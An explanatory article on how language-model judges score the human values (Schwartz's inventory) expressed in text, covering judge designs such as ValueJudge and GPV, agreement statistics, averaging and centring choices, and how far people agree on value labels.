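# Using Language Models to Score the Values Expressed in Text, and When Such Scores Can Show Drift

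## What is being measured when a language model scores values?

Value scoring measures which human values a text conveys. A researcher gives the text and a value inventory (a fixed list of values with definitions) to a language model called the judge, which returns labels or numbers. Often another language model, called the subject model, wrote the text. Researchers use the scores to compare subject models with one another, with people, or with their own earlier versions. The inventory usually comes from the work of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

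Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to quit a steady job and open a bakery. The chatbot replies, "Keep the job for now. Your family depends on that salary, so save six months of expenses first." On a scale from 0 to 6, a language model judge gives the reply 5 for security and 1 for stimulation. Someone then writes that the chatbot values security. If last year's version scored 3 for security on the same question, they may add that the chatbot's values have drifted.

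Neither claim follows from the score alone. The judge might return a 4 on a second run, or it might label any mention of savings as security. The advice might simply be what most competent advisers would give. One cautious reply is also weak evidence of what the chatbot would recommend to a user with no family and a large inheritance.

### Schwartz's theory

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. How a person ranks values matters more than how important they say each one is, because most people call most values at least mildly important but differ in which ones they put first when they cannot have everything.

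Schwartz derives ten values from three needs every human group must meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of the group. He includes conformity, for instance, because groups fall apart unless members restrain impulses that would hurt others.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
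| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
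| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order of a circle, so universalism in the bottom row is also next to self-direction in the top row. Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning that one action can serve both. For example, obeying an elder serves both tradition and conformity. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Seeking novelty tends to weaken old customs, and pursuing personal success can get in the way of helping others. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence.

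Arranging the ten values in a circle allows predictions that a plain list would not. If a trait has its most positive correlation with one value, its correlations with the others should decrease in both directions around the circle. Schwartz found this pattern for age among roughly 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. Age correlates at 0.33 with tradition and at −0.37 with stimulation, and the correlations for the values between them follow nearly the predicted order.

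The borders between the ten values are drawn for convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) stress that the circle of values is a continuum, like the colour wheel, and that researchers may divide it more or less finely. To get 19 values, they split universalism into tolerance, protection of nature and concern for justice; split self-direction, power, security, conformity and benevolence into two values each; and added humility and face (keeping up one's public image). Data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported treating the 19 as distinct.

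The continuum makes text harder to label, because a sentence near the border between two values may have no single correct label even under the theory. The bakery reply, for example, appeals to the safety of the user's family. Schwartz and colleagues note that "family security", an item in Schwartz's first questionnaire, mainly reflects personal security but also expresses the caring side of benevolence. A high benevolence score for the reply would therefore be defensible.

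### Questionnaires that people answer about themselves

Schwartz first measured these values with the Schwartz Value Survey. Respondents rate 56 or 57 abstract items, such as equality or pleasure, each with a short explanation, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The later Portrait Values Questionnaire suits children and people with less practice in abstract thinking. Respondents read 40 short portraits of people and rate how much each person is like them. One conformity portrait contains the sentence "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". A revised form, the PVQ-RR, has 57 single-sentence portraits, three for each of the 19 values.

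A value's score is the average of the respondent's ratings on its items. Researchers then usually centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's mean rating over all items, so that someone who ticks "very much like me" everywhere does not appear to hold every value more strongly than other people do. The centred scores measure the respondent's relative priorities.

Schwartz built all of these instruments for self-report, and the evidence for them comes from that use. *Personal values in human life* (Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues, 2017) says that personal values reflect what people think and state about themselves. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) found that answers to the PVQ-RR reproduced the predicted order of the 19 values across cultural groups, which shows that the questionnaire works for people describing themselves. Separate tests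 are needed to establish whether a judge measures the same thing when it applies the same definitions to a stranger's paragraph.

Another mismatch is context. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the instruments deliberately leave it out because values are supposed to hold across situations. A chatbot's reply, however, is about whatever the user asked about, such as a bakery.

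### Recognising, expressing, endorsing, acting

Papers on "the values of language models" report at least four different things, often under the same name.

The judge's job is to recognise values, which means identifying them in a text, whoever wrote it. A judge can be excellent at spotting appeals to power without favouring power in its own writing. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name the value that a short Russian text expresses most clearly, and states that the answer has nothing to do with the model's own preference or with whether the situation is morally acceptable. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) makes the same distinction for news articles and political manifestos.

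Value expression is what a text conveys about how important a value is. It includes stance, since a reply can support a value, oppose it or merely mention it. It also depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) told six models, including GPT-4-0314 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, to answer the PVQ-RR questionnaire as a person who cares about one named value. That value's score rose, and in nearly every model the other values scored lower the farther they were from it on Schwartz's circle of values, much as his theory predicts for people. One model can evidently produce many coherent value profiles, so each profile describes a model under a particular prompt.

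Endorsing a value means agreeing with it when asked directly, as on a questionnaire. Acting on a value means choosing the option it favours in a concrete situation. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the two for 56 Schwartz values in 132 scenarios, each pairing a country with a social topic. On health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power but, when offered two actions, chose the one that expressed it. Such mismatches made up 15.5% of GPT-4o-mini's cases. The paper's main statistic is an F1 score, where 1 would be perfect alignment, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.564. This looks far worse than the mismatch rate, probably because F1 gives no credit for matches on the more common answer.

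Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write possible actions, each meant to serve one of the ten values. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro, then picked actions and answered the 40-item questionnaire. The two value profiles correlated at only 0.32 for the models, and at 0.41 for the 47 people who did the same tasks.

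Failure to recognise the values does not explain this, because the four models tested correctly picked the action that matched a named value 88.7% of the time. They did somewhat worse when asked to answer as a person who holds that value, with the largest drop in Gemini-2.5-Pro. So even with identical options, the models were slightly better at recognising a value than at expressing it on request.

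In both studies, "acting" meant that the models chose from written options, and neither study observed an agent's actions. Some of the gap may also be noise. When Huang and colleagues repeated some scenarios in the human survey, people gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time, and a measure that unstable cannot correlate very highly with any other measure.

### Reliability, validity and the agreement statistics

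Reliability is how consistently repeated scoring of the same text gives the same result. Validity is how well the evidence supports the meaning someone gives to the score. A judge that assigns 5 for security to every text containing the word "savings" is perfectly reliable, but its scores are a poor measure of security.

Schwartz describes a laboratory game in which people's scores on a values questionnaire predicted their behavior. Ninety participants completed the Schwartz Value Survey and then divided money between themselves and an unidentified partner. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice, against 35% to 43% in every other group. This result is evidence for the questionnaire's validity in people. A judge's scores need comparable evidence before we can infer from "this reply scores 5 for security" that "this model puts security first".

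Checks on judges mostly rest on agreement, either between judges or between a judge and human reference labels (labels that people gave to the same texts). Raw percentages flatter the raters, because two people choosing labels blindly will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues, two people labelled each of 1,000 texts with one of the ten values and matched on 62.4% of them. With the ten labels used about equally often, they would match about 10% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.624 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.58, as the paper reports.

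Correcting for chance agreement lowers the score more when labels are rare. If two raters each mark a value as absent from 90% of texts, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% yields a kappa of only 0.44. Value labels are often rarer than that. About half the sentences in Yeste and Rosso's corpus express no value, and each of the 19 values appears in about 3% of sentences on average.

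Plain kappa also counts every mismatch as equally bad, so confusing benevolence with universalism costs as much as confusing it with power. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$. It works for any number of raters and with missing labels. The researcher can also choose how to measure the size of a disagreement, so that a 3 against a 4 counts for less than a 0 against a 6. The alpha in the questionnaire literature is an unrelated statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items for one value. It averages a modest 0.64 for the 40-item questionnaire. Schwartz and colleagues attribute such low figures to a deliberate choice of varied items to cover broad values.

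Rank correlation compares whole profiles. Spearman's version replaces the scores with their ranks and correlates the ranks, giving 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one. This suits a theory about priorities, but it ignores the overall level of the scores, so a judge that scores every value two points too high still gets a correlation of 1. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation has the same limitation. In Huang and colleagues' scenarios, the average profiles of models and people correlated at 0.99, yet the two groups occupied separable regions in a plot, mainly because the sizes of their scores differed.

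### From questionnaires to free text

Many early studies measured a model's values by giving it the questionnaire, but the answers were unreliable. With a plain prompt, Rozen and colleagues found that models answered items for the same value inconsistently. GPT-4-0314, a 2023 version of GPT-4, differed most from people in how it ranked the 19 values. It put obedience to rules first (people rank it 16th) and care for close others 18th (people rank it first). Other models in the study came much closer to the human order.

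The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In Huang and colleagues' study, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their mean across five paraphrases of the prompt, and scenario choices varied by 2.5%. The comparison is rough because the two measures use different scales. The scenarios were also multiple-choice, and open-ended replies could be more or less sensitive to wording.

A model can also endorse a value in a questionnaire without acting on it. If questionnaire answers predict a model's choices poorly, a researcher who cares about the advice users receive has good reason to score the advice itself. But while the subject model answers a questionnaire with numbers, a judge has to score its free-text replies, and any mistake the judge makes becomes part of the subject model's result.

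## How does a judge turn a text into value scores?

A judge's instructions largely determine what its scores can mean. Before scoring, researchers decide which values the judge may name, whether it must also identify the text's stance on them, and how to combine many individual judgments into one profile.

Suppose the chatbot gives the would-be baker a slightly longer answer:

> Keep the job for now. Your family depends on that salary, so save six months of expenses first. After that, if baking still excites you, open the bakery and run it your own way.

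ValueJudge, one-value rating and Generative Psychometrics for Values could each give this answer a different profile. Other teams ask a yes/no question about each value, measure how similar a text is to a description of each value, or let the judge name values in its own words.

### Detection, then stance

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked whether models give advice that matches the values they claim. They built ValueJudge, a judge that uses two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini reads the text and lists which of Schwartz's ten values are present. GPT-4.1 then assigns each listed value a stance: +1 if the final recommendation favours acting on the value, −1 if it favours acting against the value, and 0 if the text discusses the value without committing either way. Any value not listed gets the label ∅, for absent.

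Under the detection prompt, a value counts as present only if removing it would change the recommendation, and the judge must leave out any value it is less than 80% sure about. The definitions are also narrow. Benevolence requires advice that clearly puts the welfare of a particular close person first, so general kindness does not count. Stimulation requires excitement to be the goal in itself.

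For the bakery answer, GPT-4.1-mini would probably list security, because there is little reason to wait if security doesn't matter. It might also list benevolence, because of the family, and self-direction, because of the last sentence. GPT-4.1 could then give security and benevolence +1, and self-direction 0 because the advice postpones independence. Stimulation and the other six values would be absent.

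Two annotators independently labelled 240 texts written by GPT-4o to test how far people agree on such labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for whether a value is present and 0.81 for the full set of four labels (an appendix gives 0.81 for both). The full-set figure also counts every case where both annotators judged a value absent, so it could be high even if they often disagreed about a text's stance toward the values they both found in it.

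The judge did less well, with a kappa of about 0.62 against human labels. The main text gives the sample size as 240, but the appendix gives it as 160. How many labels differ at that kappa depends on how often each label is used. Suppose the judge and the annotators each mark 70% of values as absent, 25% as +1 and 5% as 0. They would match on 55.5% of labels by chance, and a kappa of 0.62 would mean they matched on 83%. They would still differ on one or two of the ten labels on a typical reply.

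Rakshit and colleagues also revised the definitions while comparing the judge's labels with the annotators'. That is a sensible way to build a judge, but the resulting judge might agree less well with people who had no part in the revision.

### Rating or comparing one value at a time

A researcher can instead ask the judge about a single named value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini this way to sort thousands of replies by whether they expressed a given value. The researchers needed the sorted replies to find patterns in a model's internal activations that go with each value.

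The rating prompt gives GPT-4o-mini the value's name and definition, the situation, the question and the reply. GPT-4o-mini answers with one of five labels, from "strongly opposes" through "neutral" to "strongly aligns". The instructions tell it to look at intentions and actions rather than rely on phrases such as "I value".

Ten such ratings make a profile. If we number the labels from −2 to +2, the bakery answer might get +2 for security, +1 each for benevolence and self-direction, and −1 for stimulation, because postponing a new venture mildly opposes novelty. ValueJudge had no score for stimulation. Naming a value forces the judge to rate it, even when the text barely touches on it.

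The same team used a pairwise prompt to test whether they could push a model towards a value by altering its activations. The prompt gave GPT-4o-mini two replies to one question and had it pick the one that expressed the target value more strongly, or call a tie. Pairwise choices don't require deciding what a score of 4 means, but they also don't measure how far each reply supports or opposes the value. If the judge picks this year's bakery answer over last year's on security, both could still support security, or both could oppose it.

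Three annotators checked 300 items and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 91.5% of the time. Agreement was lowest for self-direction (85.0%) and highest for universalism (98.3%). The annotators' agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.75.

Language models agreed with one another less. When Han and colleagues repeated the pairwise comparisons with GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen models, Fleiss' kappa between the judges was only 0.43 to 0.44. They think this is reasonable for a task with three possible answers, and the overall trends were the same under every judge. The averages were therefore steadier than the individual verdicts, and a kappa of 0.44 is much more worrying for someone who wants to know which of two particular replies expresses more security.

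The order of the replies may also affect the judge's verdict, and the printed pairwise template always puts the unaltered reply first. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between responses to the same situation and found that swapping the order shifted the choices in all 18 qualifying model configurations. Those models were choosing a response for themselves, not judging, so the size of the effect may be different for judges. But it is easy to run every comparison in both orders, and doing so shows which verdicts stay the same.

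### Splitting the text into perceptions

Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV) is the most elaborate of the three designs. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024), Ye, Xie and colleagues start from the idea that people reveal their values in what they notice and how they judge it. They call each such judgement a perception. One example, "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights", looks a lot like a questionnaire item.

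The method first cuts a long text into chunks of about 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites each chunk as a list of perceptions. A second model, ValueLlama, then scores each perception against each value. It is a version of Llama-3-8B trained on items from 44 psychological questionnaires and on a large set of values that language models wrote for everyday situations.

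For a perception $s$ and a value $v$, ValueLlama estimates the probability that $s$ is relevant to $v$, and the probabilities that it supports or opposes $v$. The score is

$$w_v(s) = p(\text{support} \mid v, s) - p(\text{oppose} \mid v, s)$$

This applies only if the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and ValueLlama classifies the perception as supporting or opposing the value. Otherwise the value stays unmeasured for that perception. The final score is the average over $S_v$, the set of perceptions that did receive a score for $v$:

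$$W_v = \frac{1}{|S_v|} \sum_{s \in S_v} w_v(s)$$

The bakery answer might yield four perceptions, with these invented scores:

| Perception | Security | Benevolence | Self-direction | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A steady job protects a family that depends on the salary | 0.86 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Savings should come before a risky move | 0.94 | – | – | – |
| An exciting venture is worth pursuing | −0.50 | – | – | 0.90 |
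| Owners should run their business their own way | – | – | 0.92 | – |
| **Average** | **0.43** | **0.75** | **0.92** | **0.90** |

The 0.86 in the top row could come from a 0.91 probability of support minus a 0.05 probability of opposition. Both probabilities measure ValueLlama's confidence, so a lukewarm remark that clearly leans towards security can score as high as a passionate one.

The average $W_v$ mostly measures how consistently a text supports a value whenever the value comes up, although Ye and colleagues define a value score as the value's relative importance. A text with one favourable remark about pleasure gets the same hedonism score as a text with fifty. All 17 models they tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, a Llama 2 model and six Qwen models, scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on benevolence and between 0.87 and 0.97 on achievement. With scores this close together, it is hard to tell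 which model puts benevolence first.

### How well GPV passed its own tests

Ye and colleagues tested the steps separately. Four trained annotators looked at 88 perceptions from 20 blog segments and judged that about 90% described the blogger's values accurately. On 200 questionnaire items that were not in its training data, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and support or opposition correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Since 146 of the 200 items supported their value, a model that always answered "support" would have been right about support or opposition 73% of the time. Questionnaire items are also short and clear, unlike many chatbot replies.

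They then ran the whole method on 791 blogs. Of 48,888 perception scores, 86.6% pointed the same way as the blogger's average for that value, which they call stability. This result is weaker than it sounds because each average is calculated from the same scores it is compared with, and about 80% of all the perceptions supported the value in question anyway. It also doesn't measure reliability in the sense of whether rescoring the same text gives the same result.

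The comparison with an older tool, the Personal Values Dictionary, is less encouraging. The dictionary counts words that psychologists have linked to each value. If both tools measure the same thing, bloggers who score high on one should score high on the other. For the four higher-order groups of values, the correlations were between 0.04 and 0.09. With 791 blogs, a correlation must reach about 0.07 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. Three of the four fall short, one of them narrowly.

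Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are not strong and argue that the dictionary is the weaker tool. In one blog, it counted the words "friendly" and "goal" although the blogger was describing a classmate. They may well be right about the dictionary, but if so, comparing GPV with it gives little support for GPV.

GPV looked better on the 17 language models. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tended to rise and fall together across models and opposite values tended to diverge, whereas questionnaires given to the same models produced almost entirely positive correlations between values. However, the team suggests that ValueLlama may have learned in training how values relate to one another. If so, some of the pattern comes from the judge, and we would expect to see it even if the subject models had no such structure.

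The last test used GPV scores to predict which of two models is safer on a separate benchmark. GPV's best result was 85.6%, compared with 67.8% and 56.7% for two questionnaire methods. That result used a value inventory based on Geert Hofstede's work on national cultures. With Schwartz's ten values, GPV got 73%. All of these percentages come from splits of only 17 models and vary a lot from split to split.

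### One reply, three profiles

Here are the invented results for the bakery answer side by side. The scales differ, so only the signs and the order are comparable.

| Value | ValueJudge (−1 to +1) | One-value rating (−2 to +2) | GPV (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +1 | +2 | 0.43 |
| Benevolence | +1 | +1 | 0.75 |
| Self-direction | 0 | +1 | 0.92 |
| Stimulation | absent | −1 | 0.90 |
| The other six | absent | 0 | unmeasured |

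The one-value rating ranks security first, while GPV ranks it last among the four values it measured. Stimulation is absent from one method's results, negative in another's and strongly positive in a third's. None of these numbers involves an obvious mistake, because the methods score the answer differently. ValueJudge scores the final recommendation, which is to wait, while the one-value rating covers the answer as a whole. GPV weights every perception equally, so the closing sentence about excitement counts as much as the advice to keep the job.

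Real scorers also disagree. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues applied five scoring methods to the same free-text answers. One was the GPV pipeline, and three used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to detect which values a text mentions. GPV and a DeBERTa method that scored texts sentence by sentence picked the same top value for only 31.3% of the answers.

The GPV pipeline gave a non-zero profile to 53.1% of answers. Keeping GPV's perceptions but replacing ValueLlama with DeBERTa raised the figure to 96.3%, so most of the all-zero profiles came from the scoring step. ValueLlama must classify a value as relevant and also as supported or opposed, while DeBERTa only has to detect the value.

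### Is silence the same as neutrality?

ValueJudge gives ∅ to a text that never mentions tradition and 0 to one that weighs tradition and reaches no conclusion. The one-value rating is "neutral" for both.

Even with ValueJudge, the difference between ∅ and 0 can be lost in later analysis. Rakshit and colleagues asked GPT-4o which values it would encourage in a given situation, had it write advice, and compared the two after changing every ∅ to 0. GPT-4o's alignment score was 0.45, where 1 is perfect and random labels get about 0.30. The researchers conclude that models fail to carry their stated values into their advice.

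Some of this gap may come from values that GPT-4o's replies leave out. If GPT-4o lists six values it would encourage and then writes a short reply that focuses on two of them, the other four count as mismatches. The judge's strictness adds to the gap. GPT-4o stated its values using textbook definitions, while ValueJudge used the narrower ones and had explicit warnings against labelling benevolence and self-direction too readily. GPT-4o often endorsed these two values, yet their alignment was close to the random level. Its advice may have left them out, or expressed them too mildly for the judge to count.

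Judge models also differ in how often they find no values in a text. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini each marked which of the ten values appeared in morals that people had drawn from stories and in morals that GPT-4o had written. GPT-4o found none in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of its own. Gemini found none in 4.8% of the human morals and 0.1% of GPT-4o's. The gap between human and model morals was 33 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge, but under 5 with Gemini.

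In *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues left scores blank where evidence was missing. Filling the gaps with zeros would have made a profile look neutral without evidence that it was. They required scores for at least 80% of the items in each of four sets of situations before comparing a model's ratings with its free text. No model configuration met that standard, so they did not claim that the ratings and free text share a value profile.

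### One value or several, with or without definitions

Some designs assign each text a single main value. In their study of Russian texts, Chetvergov and colleagues had the judge rank the three values that fit best and used the top one as its main answer. The prompt had no option for a text that expresses no value. This design suits short texts that each illustrate one value. It would label the bakery answer "security", and the main result would leave out the family and the promise of independence.

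Scorers that can assign several values to one text differ in how many they assign. Among the five methods in *STONIC*, the share of answers with more than one active value ranged from 0.3% to 95.7%. The highest share came from FULCRA, a model trained to predict a whole value profile at once. FULCRA also agreed best with the human majority in a check on 200 answers, each with three human annotations.

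This step can also lose the text's stance on a value. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) includes a prompt for identifying which of 19 values a sentence expresses. A value counts as present whether the sentence shows it as attained or constrained, so "The new dam keeps us safe" and "The flood left us with nothing" could both get the label security. This works for identifying what a text is about, but it can badly mislead as a measure of support, because a reply that attacks the pursuit of power would raise the score for power.

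The Russian study gave the judge only the names of the ten values, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training about terms such as "benevolence". *Beyond Independent Labels* supplies a short definition of each value, and ValueJudge adds worked examples and rules about what not to count.

Some evidence from a related task suggests that prompt wording matters. Rakshit and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to state its own values in 50 situations, using different versions of the prompt. With textbook definitions, 92.2% of answers matched the most common answer across versions, compared with 97.5% when the definitions described concrete advice. Reducing the answer options from five to three also raised agreement, from 84.9% to 92.3%, because answers to different versions mostly differed in strength, not direction. A judge may well behave similarly, but these figures do not measure how wording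 affects a judge's scores.

### How averaging changes the result

A single reply rarely matters on its own, so researchers average scores over many. Suppose two of a chatbot's ten replies favour stimulation, scoring 1 each, and the other eight never mention it. The chatbot's average for stimulation is 0.2 if those eight count as 0, and 1.0 if they are left out.

Now suppose a new version favours stimulation in six replies out of ten. Under the first rule its score triples to 0.6. Under the second it stays at 1.0, and nothing seems to have happened. The two averages are related in a simple way:

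$$\bar{s}_{\text{all}} = d \times \bar{s}_{\text{present}}$$

Here $d$ is the share of replies in which the judge detects the value, and $\bar{s}_{\text{present}}$ is the average stance in those replies. Reporting both shows whether a model brings a value up more often or supports it more consistently when it does. The combined average can hide a change in both, since a value that appears twice as often with half the average support gets the same score as before.

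The unit of averaging also affects the score and can even change its sign. GPV averages over perceptions, which gives long replies more weight. For example, if one long reply has ten perceptions that each score 0.8 for security, and four short replies each have one perception that scores −0.5, the average over the 14 perceptions is 0.43. Averaging within each reply first, and then across the five replies, gives −0.24.

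A judge can score a longer text as a whole or score each sentence and average the results. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues did both with DeBERTa. The two methods gave profiles with almost the same rank order (a correlation of 0.976), but the top value differed in 17.8% of answers, which is a problem for any study that reports only the top value.

Test sets need weighting too. One of the four sets of situations in *STONIC* has 3,000 items and another has 104, so the researchers averaged within each set first to keep dilemmas about AI policy from outweighing ordinary social situations.

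### What centring removes and what it hides

Researchers can centre a judge's scores just as they centre questionnaire answers. With $K$ values and a raw score $s_k$ for value $k$, the centred score is

$$c_k = s_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j$$

Take a chatbot with average scores on four values, on a scale from 0 to 6:

| | Security | Benevolence | Self-direction | Stimulation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
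| Last year, raw | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| This year, raw | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both years, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Every raw score rose by one point, so the centred profiles are identical. Centring corrects for the rise if the judge became more generous, but it hides a real change if the chatbot now fills its replies with appeals to values of every kind. We can't tell from the centred scores which of the two happened.

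Centring can also make a value's score change when its expression in the text has not. If only security had risen, from 4 to 6, the mean would have risen to 3.5, and the centred scores for benevolence, self-direction and stimulation would each have fallen by half a point, even though the chatbot's replies expressed those three values exactly as before. This happens because centred scores always sum to zero, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. A claim that a model "now cares less about benevolence" should therefore be reported with the raw scores.

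Ye and colleagues argue that using a single judge for every subject model already standardises the scores, whereas questionnaire respondents each rate in their own style. Their argument is reasonable as long as the judge's prompt also stays the same. When they gave questionnaires to their 17 models, centring the scores also helped little, and the correlations still did not match Schwartz's circle.

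Centring is even riskier when some values are unmeasured. GPV measured four values in the bakery answer, with a mean of 0.75, so security gets a centred score of −0.32. If we count the six unmeasured values as 0, the mean drops to 0.30 and security's centred score becomes +0.13, which moves it from below average to above average even though the judge scored the reply the same way.

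## Do people agree on which values a text expresses?

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its labels with people's labels, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. ValueJudge reached a kappa of 0.62 against human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement, and two people labelling the same kind of text reached 0.75. People agree much less on other kinds of text.

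### What 1,079 people saw in social media posts

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 Americans which values they saw in posts from X (formerly Twitter). The posts came from the feeds of 281 users, recruited to resemble the US population. GPT-4o removed posts that were hard to understand, then rated the rest for values so that the team could pick enough posts that might express the rarer values.

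Each participant rated 30 posts. Together they produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six people per post. Each annotation scores 19 values from 0 to 6. Before starting, participants practised on four made-up posts with clear answers and then had to get at least two of four test posts right.

Even so, two people's profiles of the same post had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.201. One person's profile correlated at 0.260 with the average of everyone else's.

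One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it expressed concern for all people, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. They disagreed about humility, which some saw in the reminder not to assume too much about strangers. Another post described an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One participant thought it was about caring and dependability, and another thought it was about the player's success.

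The correlation of 0.201 makes agreement look worse than it was. Suppose two people each rate 19 values, giving 1 to a single value and 0 to the rest. If they choose different values, they still agree on 17 of the 19, but their correlation is slightly below zero. If both give 0 to everything, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the pair is left out of the average. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the correlations to compare raters and models, not to measure absolute levels of agreement.

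They also measured how far each person's score was from the average of the others. The typical distance was 1.11 points on the 0–6 scale. It was largest for caring and humility (1.62 each) and smallest for personal security (0.41). Personal security had an average rating of 0.6 on posts that GPT-4o had flagged for it and 0.2 on the others, so most people were agreeing that it was absent. The small distance therefore doesn't show that people are good at recognising it.

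When GPT-4o was given a prompt but no extra training, its ratings had a correlation of 0.165 with individual people's ratings, lower than the correlation between people. The team then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people had agreed most. Its correlation with individuals rose to 0.294, about the same as the correlation between individuals' ratings and the average ratings of eight or more people.

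Finally, they tried to predict how a particular person would read a post. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on every value, and the team picked the 25 pairs of post and value that best captured how readers differ. All participants in the main study rated these 25 pairs, judging, for example, how far "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism. For each value, a statistical model then combined a person's answers with the fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores to predict that person's ratings of new posts. These predictions correlated at 0.334 with the real ratings.

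Most of the improvement over plain GPT-4o came from learning the average reading. Adding the 25 answers raised the correlation by only 0.04, and some of that gain may not reflect knowledge of the individual, because the statistical models also learned from ratings of about 3,000 posts, five times as many as the fine-tuning used.

### Do experts agree more?

Experts agree with one another only a little more than crowd workers do. In Milkova and Rudnev (2026), *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, the first task was to judge whether posts on the Russian network VKontakte expressed any value at all. Fleiss' kappa was 0.44 among crowd workers, 0.53 among three experts, and 0.95 among three runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

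GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency did not make it more accurate than the crowd workers. Both had an F1 score of 0.65 against the experts' majority label. (F1 combines the share of the experts' positive labels that a rater also gave with the share of the rater's positive labels that the experts also gave.) However, the crowd workers missed values in posts about politics and parental pride, while GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly found values in advertising and stock inspirational text.

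For the ten separate values, Milkova and Rudnev used GPT-4 and two groups of three experts. The first group judged one value at a time, on 200 posts per value. Their kappa averaged 0.30 and ranged from 0.09 for conformity to 0.53 for hedonism. The second group labelled 1,000 other posts and could give each post several values. Their overall kappa was 0.60, but their ten separate kappas averaged 0.49, which is the fairer comparison with the first group's 0.30.

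Longer texts don't necessarily lead to more agreement. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026), six experts read transcripts of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China and identified each person's most prominent values. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.389.

Several datasets used to test judges keep only one final set of labels. Webis-ArgValues-22 has about 5,000 short arguments, and its successor, Touché23-ValueEval, has about 9,000. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) explain in *ValuesML* that crowd workers labelled these arguments by choosing from 54 short statements, such as "Have life accepted as is" for humility. In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with several prompts and got F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.58 against the crowd's labels.

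A second crowd wouldn't have reproduced the first crowd's labels perfectly either, so the remaining disagreements aren't necessarily all GPT-4o's mistakes. Some of the gap may also come from labelling habits. When Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller model on the datasets and used it to settle the clear cases and give GPT-4o a shortlist of uncertain values, F1 rose to 0.66 on one dataset and 0.69 on the other.

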